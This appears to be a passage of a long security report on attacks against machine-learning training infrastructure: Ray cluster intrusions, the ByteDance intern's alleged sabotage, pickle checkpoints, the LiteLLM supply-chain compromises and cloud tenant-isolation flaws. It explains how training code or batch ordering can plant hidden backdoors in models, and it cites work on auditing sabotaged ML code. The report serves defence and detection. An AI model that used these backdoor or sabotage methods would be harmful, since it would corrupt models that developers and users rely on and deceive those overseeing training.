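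The attackers also interfered with legitimate work. Several criminal groups were competing for the same clusters, and their scripts killed rival miners along with any other process that used more than a quarter of a processor's capacity. A training job could easily exceed that limit. Killing it would delay the team and force a restart from the last checkpoint, but it would not change what the model learned.

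The evidence that the second group stole models or datasets is weaker. Lumelsky and Elbaz found proprietary model files on some machines. One server was connected to shared storage that held a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. They write that attackers could steal such files, not that they observed anyone doing so.

The same access may have allowed contamination, especially on the hijacked machines where the attackers had gained full administrator rights. Lumelsky and Elbaz don't report whether the hijacked server could write to the shared storage, and they don't describe any check for altered datasets or models. Such a check needs earlier copies or digests of private files, which outside researchers seldom have. The owners may have checked their own files without publishing the results.

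This group probably did not tamper with models, because doing so would not have helped it earn money from mining, and a model that suddenly misbehaved might have drawn attention to the intrusion. But the clusters were open to anyone and the miners were not alone on them, so others may have tampered with models. An owner who finds a mining program on a Ray cluster should therefore check the models as well as remove the miner.

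### A web page that could submit jobs

The second Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, affected clusters that were never exposed to the internet. Many developers run Ray on their own laptops, where only programs on the same machine should be able to reach it. A web browser is one of those programs, so Ray rejected any request that carried a browser's usual identifying label. Saglam (2026), writing for Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that this check failed because Firefox and Safari, unlike Chrome, let code in a web page change the label.

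Browsers also stop a page on one site from freely using another site's services. Attackers got around this rule with DNS rebinding, which changes the network address behind their own site's name to that of the visitor's machine. The browser still treats it as the same site. A developer who opened a malicious page, or only saw a malicious advertisement, could unknowingly submit the attacker's job to Ray. Lumelsky had suggested how to defeat the label check, and a researcher at the security company Socket built the full attack and reported it.

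Ray's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), warns that the browser can also relay the attack to Ray clusters inside a company's private network. This weakens Anyscale's original argument, because the harmful request would still arrive from a colleague's laptop even if the operator had kept every outside machine away from the cluster, as the documentation required. Requiring a token would have blocked the request, because the malicious page cannot read the token.

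On 17 August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added this flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal civilian agencies until 20 August to deal with it. Saglam says the listing is accurate, and Intruder's *CVE-2025-62593*, a vulnerability page that reproduces CISA's data, gives the same dates. According to The Next Web, CISA published no details of the attacks and listed the flaw's use in ransomware as unknown. The listing is therefore good evidence that somebody exploited the flaw, but it contains no information about who the victims were or whether anyone accessed or altered their models.

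### The authentication Ray has added

Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, fixed the browser flaw and introduced token authentication, just under two years after Anyscale's promise. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, had announced token authentication as "opt-out", but the advisory describes it as disabled by default, and Saglam's August 2026 post still called it opt-in.

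Upgrading to Ray 2.52.0 fixes the browser flaw but not the older weakness, because a cluster running that version with default settings still accepts jobs from anyone who can reach it. VulnCheck, a vulnerability research company, registered this default as a separate flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* records its withdrawal six days later, on the grounds that the behaviour fits Ray's security model and that the entry conflicted with the disputed one from 2023. A company that tracks only accepted vulnerabilities could therefore upgrade, see no open warnings and remain exposed.

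Later versions change the default. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) also records a related flaw, through which a web page could delete jobs.

| Ray version | Change |
|---|---|
| 2.52.0 | Closes CVE-2025-62593; adds tokens, off by default |
| 2.54.0 | Stops web pages from deleting jobs |
| 2.59 | Turns tokens on by default for local clusters, with an exception |
| 2.61 | Turns tokens on for every cluster unless the operator disables them |

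The exception in 2.59 is a cluster that a developer starts by hand on a machine with no token. According to Ray's authentication guide, the cluster starts without protection and logs a warning. From 2.61, starting a cluster this way fails until the developer creates a token or turns authentication off.

All machines and users in the cluster share the same secret token. It does not expire, and Ray stores it in plain text by default. To remove one person's access, the operator must restart the cluster with a new token and give it to everyone else. A malicious job may also be able to read the token from the machine it runs on, which could let the intruder return after the operator has deleted the job. Ray can instead grant access through Kubernetes permissions, but these also control only who may enter the cluster.

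### One cluster as one trust boundary

Ray's developers advise operators to run separate clusters for any workloads that need protection from each other. Everything inside one Ray cluster therefore lies within a single trust boundary. If ten teams share a cluster, each is only as secure as the team with the least secure laptop or the most carelessly written script.

If one Ray cluster runs all of the training on the example platform described earlier, and its jobs can write to all of the stored models, an intruder with a stolen token can affect all twelve applications with one malicious job. The operator could move base model B2 and its two derived models to a second cluster that can read corpus C but not change it, and that has no access to the other models. An intruder on the second cluster could then affect only the four applications built on B2. The storage permissions matter as much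 as the second cluster, because an intruder on either cluster could still access everything if both held the same credentials for the same data store.

Giving each team a separate cluster can waste GPUs if the machines sit idle between jobs. Operators can reduce that waste by running many small Ray clusters on the same hardware with KubeRay, a tool that manages Ray on Kubernetes. Saglam describes how KubeRay generates a different token for each cluster or job. The protection between teams then depends on how well Kubernetes isolates their containers.

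The boundary also determines how much an owner has to examine after an intrusion. The ShadowRay code copied itself to every machine that Ray listed, so an owner who finds it on one machine has to treat the whole cluster as compromised. The owner then has to replace every credential the cluster's jobs could read and examine every artifact those jobs could have written to since the first possible date of entry. For a cluster that was open throughout the second campaign, that date could be as early as September 2024, fourteen months before Oligo reported the attacks.

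## Sabotaged training runs at ByteDance, 2024

In 2024 an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, interfered with colleagues' training jobs on machines his team shared. He already had an account, so he did not have to break in like the intruders at Hugging Face and on the Ray clusters. He has admitted that he set out to disrupt a colleague's work, whereas those intruders wanted test answers or cryptocurrency. He and his former colleagues disagree about how long the interference lasted and whether he altered what the models learned.

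### What ByteDance confirmed and denied

ByteDance made its first public statement in October 2024, after posts about the sabotage had spread on Chinese social media. Rogelberg (2024) reported that the company had dismissed an intern from its commercial technology team in August for maliciously interfering with model training. ByteDance denied that he had affected its online business, its commercial projects or its large models. It called the rumoured figures, 8,000 GPUs and losses of tens of millions of dollars, "seriously exaggerated".

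The headline of Rogelberg's article nevertheless gives $10 million in damages as a fact, while the article itself attributes that sum to the social media posts. ByteDance claimed much less when it sued. *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training* (Xu, 2024) reports that the company sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) for losses, 20,000 yuan for expenses, and a public apology. A court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted the case on 25 November 2024.

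ByteDance made its main allegations in an internal notice of 5 November, summarised in 申妈的朋友圈's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), an article on the intern's later career. According to the notice, between June and July 2024 the intern wrote and altered code to attack the training jobs of a team research project because he was unhappy with how the team divided its resources. Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* describes the target as infrastructure for training large language models. That does not fit ByteDance's denial, or his colleagues' later account, in which the affected projects generated images and video.

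### The judgment and the intern's account

The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected its 8-million-yuan claim and its demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. The intern also forfeited all his wages, according to 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*, which relays a Bloomberg report. He says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of intern pay plus some of the company's legal costs, so the forfeited wages may be part of that sum.

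The intern, Tian Keyu, gave his version in a podcast released on 12 October 2026. He said a new intern had been taking other people's computing resources and stopping their programs, and that the team's leader did nothing when colleagues complained. Tian said he then had GPT write a program that froze or stopped the new intern's jobs, so that others could use the machines. He said he did this by hand about five times in roughly ten days and never touched anyone else's experiments. He accepts the damages and calls his conduct wrong, but rejects the word "poisoning".

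Tian now says he never denied what he did, which differs from what others report him as having said in 2024. Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* cites an unnamed insider's claim that he repeatedly denied any wrongdoing during the investigations. Unnamed insiders quoted by 申妈的朋友圈 say he blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours.

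His motive is also unclear. 聯合新聞網 reports that he wanted to free computing power for other researchers. am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元* says he admitted wanting the computing power for his own project, which he thought more valuable. Both outlets rely on Bloomberg's reporting, but am730 received it through several intermediaries, so its version is weaker evidence.

### What his colleagues allege

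The detailed accusations made in October 2024 were anonymous, but on the day of the podcast former colleagues published a page of statements and evidence. 凤凰网科技 counted three people who had signed it and checked their public profiles, which showed that two were joint first authors of the paper on Goku, a video-generation project. 虎嗅's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an opinion piece published a day later, counts five.

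| | ByteDance's notice | Tian | Named colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June to July 2024 | About ten days | March to 30 July 2024 |
| Work affected | A team research project | One intern's jobs | LlamaGen, then Goku |
| Method | Writing and altering code | A program that stopped or froze jobs | Altered model files and training software, as well as stopped jobs |

By the colleagues' account, the sabotage began with LlamaGen, a small image-generation project that used fewer than 100 GPUs. Someone had added noise to the files of a language model that LlamaGen used to interpret text, and its images degenerated into blotches of colour. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026), which gives the fullest timeline, reports that the project's leader spent weeks adjusting his settings and checking the storage. Training recovered once he downloaded a clean copy of the weights from Hugging Face and locked its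 permissions. Any other project that loaded the altered files from the shared disk would have had the same fault.

The colleagues say the sabotage moved to Goku after April, when ByteDance began directing more GPUs to video generation. They describe changes to the optimiser (the code that adjusts the weights after each batch), the data shuffling and the logged values. Unlike stopping a job, these changes would have affected what a model learned.

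On 30 July an engineer examined one troublesome machine and found that somebody had edited its installed copy of PyTorch, the library that ran the training. The login records listed only the machine's owners and Tian, who said he had logged in to study the code. The next day the team found sabotage programs in his personal directory.

If those files are genuine and his, they contradict his claim that he only stopped jobs. But the colleagues also say that members of the group could write to one another's directories on the shared storage, so that they didn't have to keep several copies of very large files. If his directory was on that storage, finding the programs there does not prove that he wrote them. The login records are better evidence, though they cover only one machine. A log of who created each file would help establish who wrote the programs. Tian had not answered the new allegations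 by 15 October, and Z Finance warns that its timeline is based on one side's account.

The colleagues describe contamination of models in training, which wasted their time and computing power. No source reports that an altered model reached an application. Z Finance describes the team repeatedly discarding checkpoints that had taken weeks to produce, which is consistent with ByteDance's statement that its products were unaffected.

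### Checkpoints that run code

Anonymous accounts in 2024 alleged a different route: the intern had hidden code in shared checkpoints, and the code ran when colleagues' jobs loaded them. ByteDance's notice mentions only writing and altering code. The colleagues' page, as 虎嗅 summarises it, describes edited libraries and a hidden way of sending commands through the shared disk. The checkpoint route is therefore unconfirmed in this case, but it is a real weakness of shared platforms.

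PyTorch traditionally stores checkpoints with pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, which can include calls to almost any function on the machine. The loading program carries out these instructions before anyone can inspect the weights, and they run with the permissions of the job that loads the file. If another team's job loads a checkpoint from a folder, a person who can write only to that folder could use the checkpoint to alter anything the job can write to.

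Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face introduced in 2022, contains no instructions to execute. Each file begins with a short description of each block of numbers (its name, type, shape and position), followed by the numbers, so a program can read it without running any code from it. In 2023 the security company Trail of Bits reviewed the safetensors library and found no flaw that let a file run code. It did find gaps in how strictly the library checked a file's structure, which the developers fixed.

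Converting old files was a weaker point. HiddenLayer showed in 2024 that Hugging Face's service for converting models to safetensors had to load the old pickle files first, so a malicious model could take over the service. An attacker could then have posed as the official conversion bot and proposed altered models to other repositories. Operators should therefore convert archives of old checkpoints on an isolated machine with no valuable credentials.

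PyTorch's own safeguard is a restricted loading mode called `weights_only`, which accepts a limited set of object types and refuses other instructions. It became the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. Three months later the developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a malicious checkpoint run code even in restricted mode in version 2.5.1 and earlier. Teams that had followed the advice to turn the mode on manually had therefore been exposed. Another flaw, CVE-2026-24747, let a crafted file corrupt memory in the same mode in versions before 2.10. Restricted loading still has to check each instruction in a pickle file, and an error in those checks can let an attack through, whereas safetensors files contain no such instructions.

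Neither method would have stopped the sabotage the colleagues describe. Noisy weights are valid numbers, so they load normally from a safetensors file. A safe file format also cannot protect a job that runs on an altered copy of PyTorch.

### Why the faults looked ordinary

Two training runs with the same code rarely give the same result, even when nobody has tampered with them. They may start from different random weights and process the data in a different order. Even when both are fixed, GPUs may add numbers in a different sequence, and the tiny rounding differences grow over thousands of steps. A slightly worse model is therefore weak evidence of sabotage.

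Large training runs also fail often without sabotage. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours, and attributes roughly 78 per cent to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Goku's engineers had similar possible explanations. 虎嗅 describes one machine in a hundred malfunctioning and then working again after a restart. According to Z Finance, the engineers suspected, among other things, rounding errors in PyTorch and a network switch that was losing data.

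They might have learned more from the rate of failure than from any single failure. Z Finance reports that in the worst period Goku ran for only two or three hours between restarts, on about a hundred machines with several hundred GPUs. Even if the cluster had 800 GPUs, it was failing at least twenty times as often per GPU as Meta's. The comparison would not have proved sabotage, because new software can fail that often from its own bugs, but it would have been a reason to stop blaming the hardware and examine the software on each machine.

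The colleagues say that Tian attended the daily troubleshooting meetings and read the group's messages, so he would have known what they planned to test next. According to 虎嗅, ByteDance's security staff watched for outside intruders and leaked data but not for one researcher spoiling another's experiment.

Cruder sabotage can also go unnoticed for hours. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports an unrelated case in Beijing, in which an engineer used an old account to delete another department's files from a cluster his team had left. Maintenance staff noticed after 17 hours, by which time he had destroyed 89 terabytes of training material and models. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison. Cancelling his account when his team moved would have prevented the deletion, but that step would not have helped at ByteDance, where Tian's work gave him a reason to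 use the platform.

### Changing training without changing the stored data

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) had already shown that someone who can change only the training code can plant a backdoor in a model, not just ruin a run. The attack altered the code that computes the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The attacker could not change the dataset, watch the training or see the finished model.

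During training, the altered code made copies of some inputs, added a trigger and assigned the label the attacker wanted. It then replaced the ordinary loss with a weighted sum:

*L = a × L(main task) + b × L(backdoor task)*

The code adjusted the weights *a* and *b* during training so that the model learned the backdoor without losing much accuracy on its main task. In one experiment with ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the trigger was a single pixel. The model's ordinary accuracy fell from 69.1 to 68.9 per cent, and it gave the attacker's label to 99 per cent of images with that pixel. Nobody would notice a loss of 0.2 points among the usual differences between runs, and anyone inspecting the stored photographs would find nothing wrong.

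*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) describes an attack that also leaves the loss unchanged and alters only the order in which the model receives its examples. Training uses small batches and relies on random selection to make each one roughly representative of the whole dataset. An attacker who chooses the batches can make them unrepresentative. To reproduce the effect of a poisoned example, the attacker searches for clean examples that together push the weights in nearly the same direction.

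In tests on image and text classifiers, one maliciously ordered epoch (a single pass through the data) could slow learning or wipe out the progress made so far. Chosen orders could also plant a backdoor. The attacker could choose batches using a substitute model trained alongside the victim's, without seeing inside the victim's model.

The models in both experiments were small by current standards, so the figures do not predict what would happen to a large language model. The colleagues' allegations about Goku involve the same two parts of the process but a cruder aim, and no one has alleged that Goku contained a backdoor. A shuffle that changes unpredictably makes a fault hard to reproduce, without the careful selection of each batch that Shumailov et al. needed.

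Inspecting the finished model may not reveal a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Machine Learning Backdoors*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for one simple type of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find it, even with full access to the weights and training data. The proof does not extend to large neural networks. Reading the code is also unreliable. In Redwood Research's *research sabotage in ml codebases*, the best AI auditor and the human reviewers each located planted flaws only about half the time.

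### Reruns and other comparisons

A team can look for such tampering by repeating a short stretch of training and comparing the result with the original run. The repeat starts from a checkpoint saved before the trouble began and uses a trusted version of the code, freshly installed libraries on clean machines, and the same batches in the same order. Repeating one per cent of the 47-day Olmo 3 base run, for example, would take about eleven hours on the same number of machines.

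Untampered runs vary, so the team needs several clean reruns to know how much variation to expect. Suppose five of them end with losses of 2.410, 2.411, 2.412, 2.413 and 2.414. Their average is 2.412 and their standard deviation is about 0.0016. An original run that ended at 2.414 would look normal, but one that ended at 2.431 would be twelve standard deviations above the average, too far to attribute to chance.

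A model that performs normally might still contain a backdoor, because the change in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment barely affected ordinary performance. Comparing weights is a stronger check, but it works best if clean runs match exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieved exact matches across different types of GPU by controlling how the machines rounded their results. They tested an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million, both far smaller than most models now in use. Where exact matching is possible, any difference in the final digest shows that something in the original run departed from the record.

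A rerun on the same machine with the same libraries may repeat the sabotage. The team should replace the weights, then the libraries, then the machine, one at a time. LlamaGen's leader fixed his problem this way, but only after weeks of looking elsewhere. If a fault disappears with a fresh copy of PyTorch, the team knows to examine the files in the old copy.

Some checks do not require a training run. Comparing the digests of a machine's installed libraries with those of the official release would have exposed the edited copy of PyTorch, and an automatic check before each job could have found it on the first day. File dates would not have revealed the edit if, as the colleagues say, the saboteur restored them. The team could also have compared consecutive checkpoints to measure how much the weights had changed, instead of relying on a logged value that the altered code may have falsified.

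Replaying the data requires a record of which examples went into each batch. The sampling code normally derives the order from a fixed random seed, but a saved seed cannot be relied on to reproduce that order if someone has altered the code. The team therefore needs to log each batch as the model receives it. It also needs to store that log, the trusted checkpoint and the reference digests where people who run training jobs cannot rewrite them.

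## The Trivy and LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

Goku's engineers could have detected the edited copy of PyTorch by comparing it with the official release, but this check fails if the official release is itself malicious. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM under its genuine name. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call more than 100 language models from different companies in the same format. The group probably gained the access it needed to publish them by first compromising Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM's developers used to check their software for known vulnerabilities.

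### From the scanner to the right to publish

An automated build tests, scans and packages a project's code whenever a developer changes it. A tool that runs in a build job can usually read any publishing passwords available to that job.

Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* dates the attack on Trivy to 19 March. The attackers used a service account belonging to Aqua Security, Trivy's developer, to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, as a download and as container images. They also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub's build service to malicious code.

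LiteLLM's build installed the newest available version of Trivy each time it ran. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the build ran the malicious version of Trivy, and the credentials that the attackers later used to publish LiteLLM were stolen. Boost Security found that the build had access to more than 230 secrets, including the password for publishing LiteLLM, cloud keys and what appears from its name to be a Hugging Face token.

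However, the build logs do not confirm JFrog's account. In every run that Boost Security sampled between 19 and 24 March, the job installed Trivy 0.69.3, a clean version, because its package source was still supplying that version. The malicious Trivy may have run from a container image or on a developer's computer instead. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that LiteLLM believes Trivy was the origin. The connection is likely, since the same group attacked both projects five days apart, but nobody has published evidence of the exact route.

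If the theft did happen in the build, running the scanner in a separate job without the publishing password would have prevented it, because a scanner has to read the code but doesn't have to publish it.

### Two releases under the genuine name

The attackers skipped LiteLLM's build and uploaded their packages directly to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site most Python programmers install libraries from. According to Integrity360 (2026), version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. TeamPCP's code reached users within minutes, whereas the agents at Hugging Face had gained write access to source code but released nothing.

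The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy, a server that passes requests on to models. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python processes every time it starts, so the code ran even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM. The code collected passwords, cloud keys, database credentials and Kubernetes tokens, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen data, reports that the code also tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters and installed a program to maintain the attackers' access.

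Researchers discovered and reported the malware after an error made it start copies of itself until it crashed one of their systems. A public warning appeared on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48. An hour later the attackers used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to close the warning, and they flooded it with comments. Boost Security counted 293 meaningless replies among 334, many from accounts that seemed to belong to real developers. The attackers also made 70 of LiteLLM's private repositories public in just over three minutes.

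### How long the packages were available

LiteLLM reports that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours.

PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI runs the site and imposed the quarantine. It received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so a quarantine after 40 minutes would have come before the first report. The number of downloads also rules out 40 minutes. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or 68,000 times in 40 minutes across all versions, but PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions alone. An early count in InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive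 Information* (2026) was much lower, at over 40,000.

At the normal rate, there would be about 258,000 installations in 152 minutes, so the 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions were roughly 46 per cent of the expected total. This is consistent with PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of installations take whatever version is latest. The download count may overstate the number of victims, because an automated build may download the same package dozens of times a day.

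### The estimate of exposed organisations

Investigators later obtained what appear to be the files the attackers stole, which are better evidence of who was affected. Hudson Rock analysed an archive of 433,909 files and attributed 118,829 of them, each a copy of data from a build machine, to 2,488 corporate domains. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the domains include those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce.

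The security company CloudSEK analysed roughly 434,000 files and estimated that more than 2,500 organisations were potentially exposed. The file counts are so close that both companies probably analysed the same collection, in which case their results do not confirm each other. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) uses a lower figure in its headline and warns that CloudSEK's totals are not a count of victims.

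A company's domain may appear in a stolen file because a contractor's build machine held its address, even if nobody entered the company's systems. A stolen password may also have expired before anyone tried it. CloudSEK obtained its files from confidential sources, so outsiders cannot easily check them. Some of the files may not come from LiteLLM, since SOCRadar (2026) reports that the exposure began before the malicious packages reached PyPI. The total could also be too low, because Hudson Rock attributed only about 27 per cent of the files.

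SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that the attack affected over 430,000 build pipelines. That number is suspiciously close to the number of files, and Hudson Rock's count of files per domain suggests one organisation often accounts for many files.

Later intrusions are even harder to attribute. In *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches*, Hudson Rock reconstructs the routes attackers "likely used" in six of them, but it inferred these routes from the stolen files.

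### What Mercor confirmed

Mercor recruits specialists whose work AI laboratories use to develop their models. TechInformed reports that Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. Mercor said it had acted promptly to contain the incident, had hired outside investigators, and would keep its customers and contractors informed.

The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data and published samples. These referred to Slack messages and what looked like support tickets, and included two videos that supposedly showed contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor has confirmed that the LiteLLM attack affected it, but declined to say whether Lapsus$'s claims were connected with the attack, or whether anyone had taken or misused customers' or contractors' data.

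A supplier like Mercor could pass contamination to several laboratories at once if an intruder altered its contractors' work before delivery. Lapsus$ claimed only to have copied data, and nobody has reported any changes to the material Mercor supplied.

### Stolen credentials and the models behind them

The malware stole credentials. Some of them, such as cloud keys and Kubernetes tokens, could have let the attackers alter training data or models, but no published account describes this happening at any affected organisation.

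LiteLLM can also reach training machines without anyone choosing to install it. SOCRadar lists several packages that may install it as a dependency, including MLflow, which teams use to record training runs and keep a model registry. A team that installed MLflow on a worker on the morning of 24 March could have received the malicious LiteLLM with it.

Removing the package does not undo the theft, so an affected team has to replace the exposed credentials and check everything those credentials could have been used to change, as after the Ray intrusions. If the machine also ran a malicious version of Trivy, the period to check may begin on 19 March.

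### Why fixed versions escaped

A project can be set to install the latest version of LiteLLM or one exact version, such as 1.82.6, which is called pinning. An installer set to 1.82.6 ignores 1.82.7, so most pinned installations were unaffected without their owners doing anything that day. LiteLLM's official container image was safe because its list of requirements pinned exact versions.

Pinning LiteLLM alone is not enough if other packages bring in their own dependencies. PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists every package a project needs, direct or indirect, with the digest of each file. The installer rejects any file whose digest differs from the one listed. A list without digests gives weaker protection, because the installer can't detect whether the file for a given version has changed.

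GitHub version tags can be moved, so a project that had pinned Trivy's GitHub Action to one of the 75 tags altered in the attack still received malicious code. Only pinning to a specific commit hash would have kept it on the original code.

If a developer had updated a lock file at noon on 24 March, it would have recorded the malicious package's digest as correct. PyPI therefore also suggests a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases less than, for example, three days old. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both malicious versions, since PyPI quarantined them within hours. However, a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the team makes an exception for them.

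### The second compromise, in October

After March, LiteLLM strengthened its release process by signing its container images and allowing only an account tied to one office laptop to publish, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. Attackers still took over the process on 21 October 2026 and released a malicious version, 1.107.0. LiteLLM (2026) admits that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" this version, so users could not have detected the attack by checking the signature.

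The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports, citing the project's own analysis, that a developer put the master key to an experimental service in a public repository on 27 May. The team noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October the attackers used it to get the GitHub token of one of the organisation's owners, and from there they got two engineers' tokens. At the start of the week of 21 October, LiteLLM loosened its release rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attackers used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it.

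This time the public container images were malicious too. Anyone who fetched the image labelled "latest" between 11:46 and 14:20 UTC received the malware, but deployments pinned to an earlier image did not. PyPI removed the package in less than two hours, after about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could use at the victims' expense, which suggests a financial motive.

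### PyTorch and Ultralytics

Two earlier attacks on machine-learning packages took different routes.

| Compromise | How the malicious package reached users | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, December 2022 | A package on PyPI had the same name as one of PyTorch's own components | Copied keys, files and system details |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Attackers inserted code during the automated build, then uploaded further versions with a stolen token | Mined cryptocurrency |
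| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Attackers uploaded it directly with stolen credentials | Stole credentials |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Attackers took over the official release process | Stole credentials |

PyTorch's nightly versions, which are test releases built every day, relied on a component that PyTorch kept in its own package index. An attacker registered the component's name on PyPI, and for five days at the end of 2022, installers that checked both places chose the attacker's copy. The stable releases were unaffected. An installer using a lock file with digests would have rejected the substitute despite its matching name.

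Ultralytics publishes widely used software for recognising objects in images. Attackers hid commands in the name of a code branch, and the project's build service ran them when it processed a proposed change from that branch. The published packages contained a cryptocurrency-mining program that was not in the public source code.

LiteLLM's public code was also clean in both of its compromises, so comparing the packages with that code could have exposed them. After the March attack, LiteLLM made this comparison for versions 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and found that they matched the code. The comparison is simple for readable Python files but harder for compiled code, like the malware in the October release, because the checker has to repeat the build and get exactly the same file.

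## Flaws between customers of cloud training services, and the barriers that answer them

TeamPCP had to steal credentials before it could publish code for other people's machines to run, but a customer of a cloud training service can run code on the provider's machines from the first day. Training a model means running the customer's program, which the provider has to keep away from every other customer's data and models. Since 2024, security researchers have got past the barriers between customers at several well-known services.

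Some of the flaws researchers found let one customer affect another. Others let a user with few permissions gain more within one customer's account, which endangers the teams sharing that account but not the provider's other customers. The researchers mostly experimented on their own accounts, and none of their reports describes a criminal using the flaws. Their work therefore shows what an intruder could have altered, but it does not establish that any real application was contaminated.

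### From one training job to SAP's whole cluster

The German software company SAP runs AI Core, a service where businesses train and run models. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how the security company's researchers started with an ordinary customer's basic permissions. They submitted a training job, which SAP ran in a pod on a Kubernetes cluster that many customers shared.

The pod could reach almost nothing on SAP's internal network, because a proxy in the same pod filtered its traffic. SAP rejected any job configured to run as administrator, but it accepted jobs that used the proxy's user ID, and the filter let that user's traffic through. By choosing that ID, the researchers could send requests anywhere on the internal network.

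Several services on that network accepted requests from anyone who could reach them. Six file stores required no password and held code and training datasets in folders sorted by customer. An old installation tool took commands from any sender. The researchers became administrators of the cluster by giving the tool a package to install. They could then read customers' passwords for outside services such as Amazon's cloud. They also obtained keys that would have let them replace the container images SAP used to run its own service.

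With this access, an attacker could have edited another company's training data, changed the answers of its running models, or put malicious code into an image that SAP would run for everyone. Wiz reports that the research compromised no customer data. The researchers did list real customers' folders, so Wiz presumably means that they took and changed nothing.

Wiz reported the flaws on 25 January 2024. SAP repaired the first of them on 16 February and replaced the exposed secrets, but twelve days later the researchers bypassed the repair using two new flaws. SAP finished the repairs in May. Requiring passwords on the internal services would have helped more than a better filter, since the researchers would have had little to take after getting past the proxy.

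### A queue that Replicate's customers shared

Replicate runs models that its customers package as containers. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how researchers uploaded a container with their own code. They had full rights within it, but they could not escape to the host machine, and the container held no credentials for the cluster.

Another container in the same pod shared the researchers' network connection. It kept an unencrypted link open to a queue where Replicate stored many customers' requests and the models' answers. The queue required a password, but the other container had already supplied it, so the researchers could insert their own commands into the open link. They redirected the results of a request they had sent from a second account of their own. They received the prompt and the answer, and showed that they could change the answer.

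An attacker could therefore have contaminated an application without altering its model. A company that noticed strange answers could have checked the model's weights and training data and found nothing wrong. Replicate fixed the flaw soon after Wiz reported it in January 2024. Encrypting the link would have blocked the inserted commands, and giving each customer a separate queue would have limited the damage to one account.

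### Swapped uploads on Google Vertex AI

In early 2026 an outsider could have replaced a model while its owner was uploading it to Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning platform. *Pickle in the Middle*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains the method. The attacker needed only their own Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often public.

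Google's Python library for Vertex AI first copies an uploaded model to a bucket, a named storage area. If the customer had not chosen a bucket, the library formed a name from the project's ID and region and used any bucket with that name, without checking who owned it. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an attacker could create the expected bucket first and open it to everyone. The library would then copy the victim's model into the attacker's bucket.

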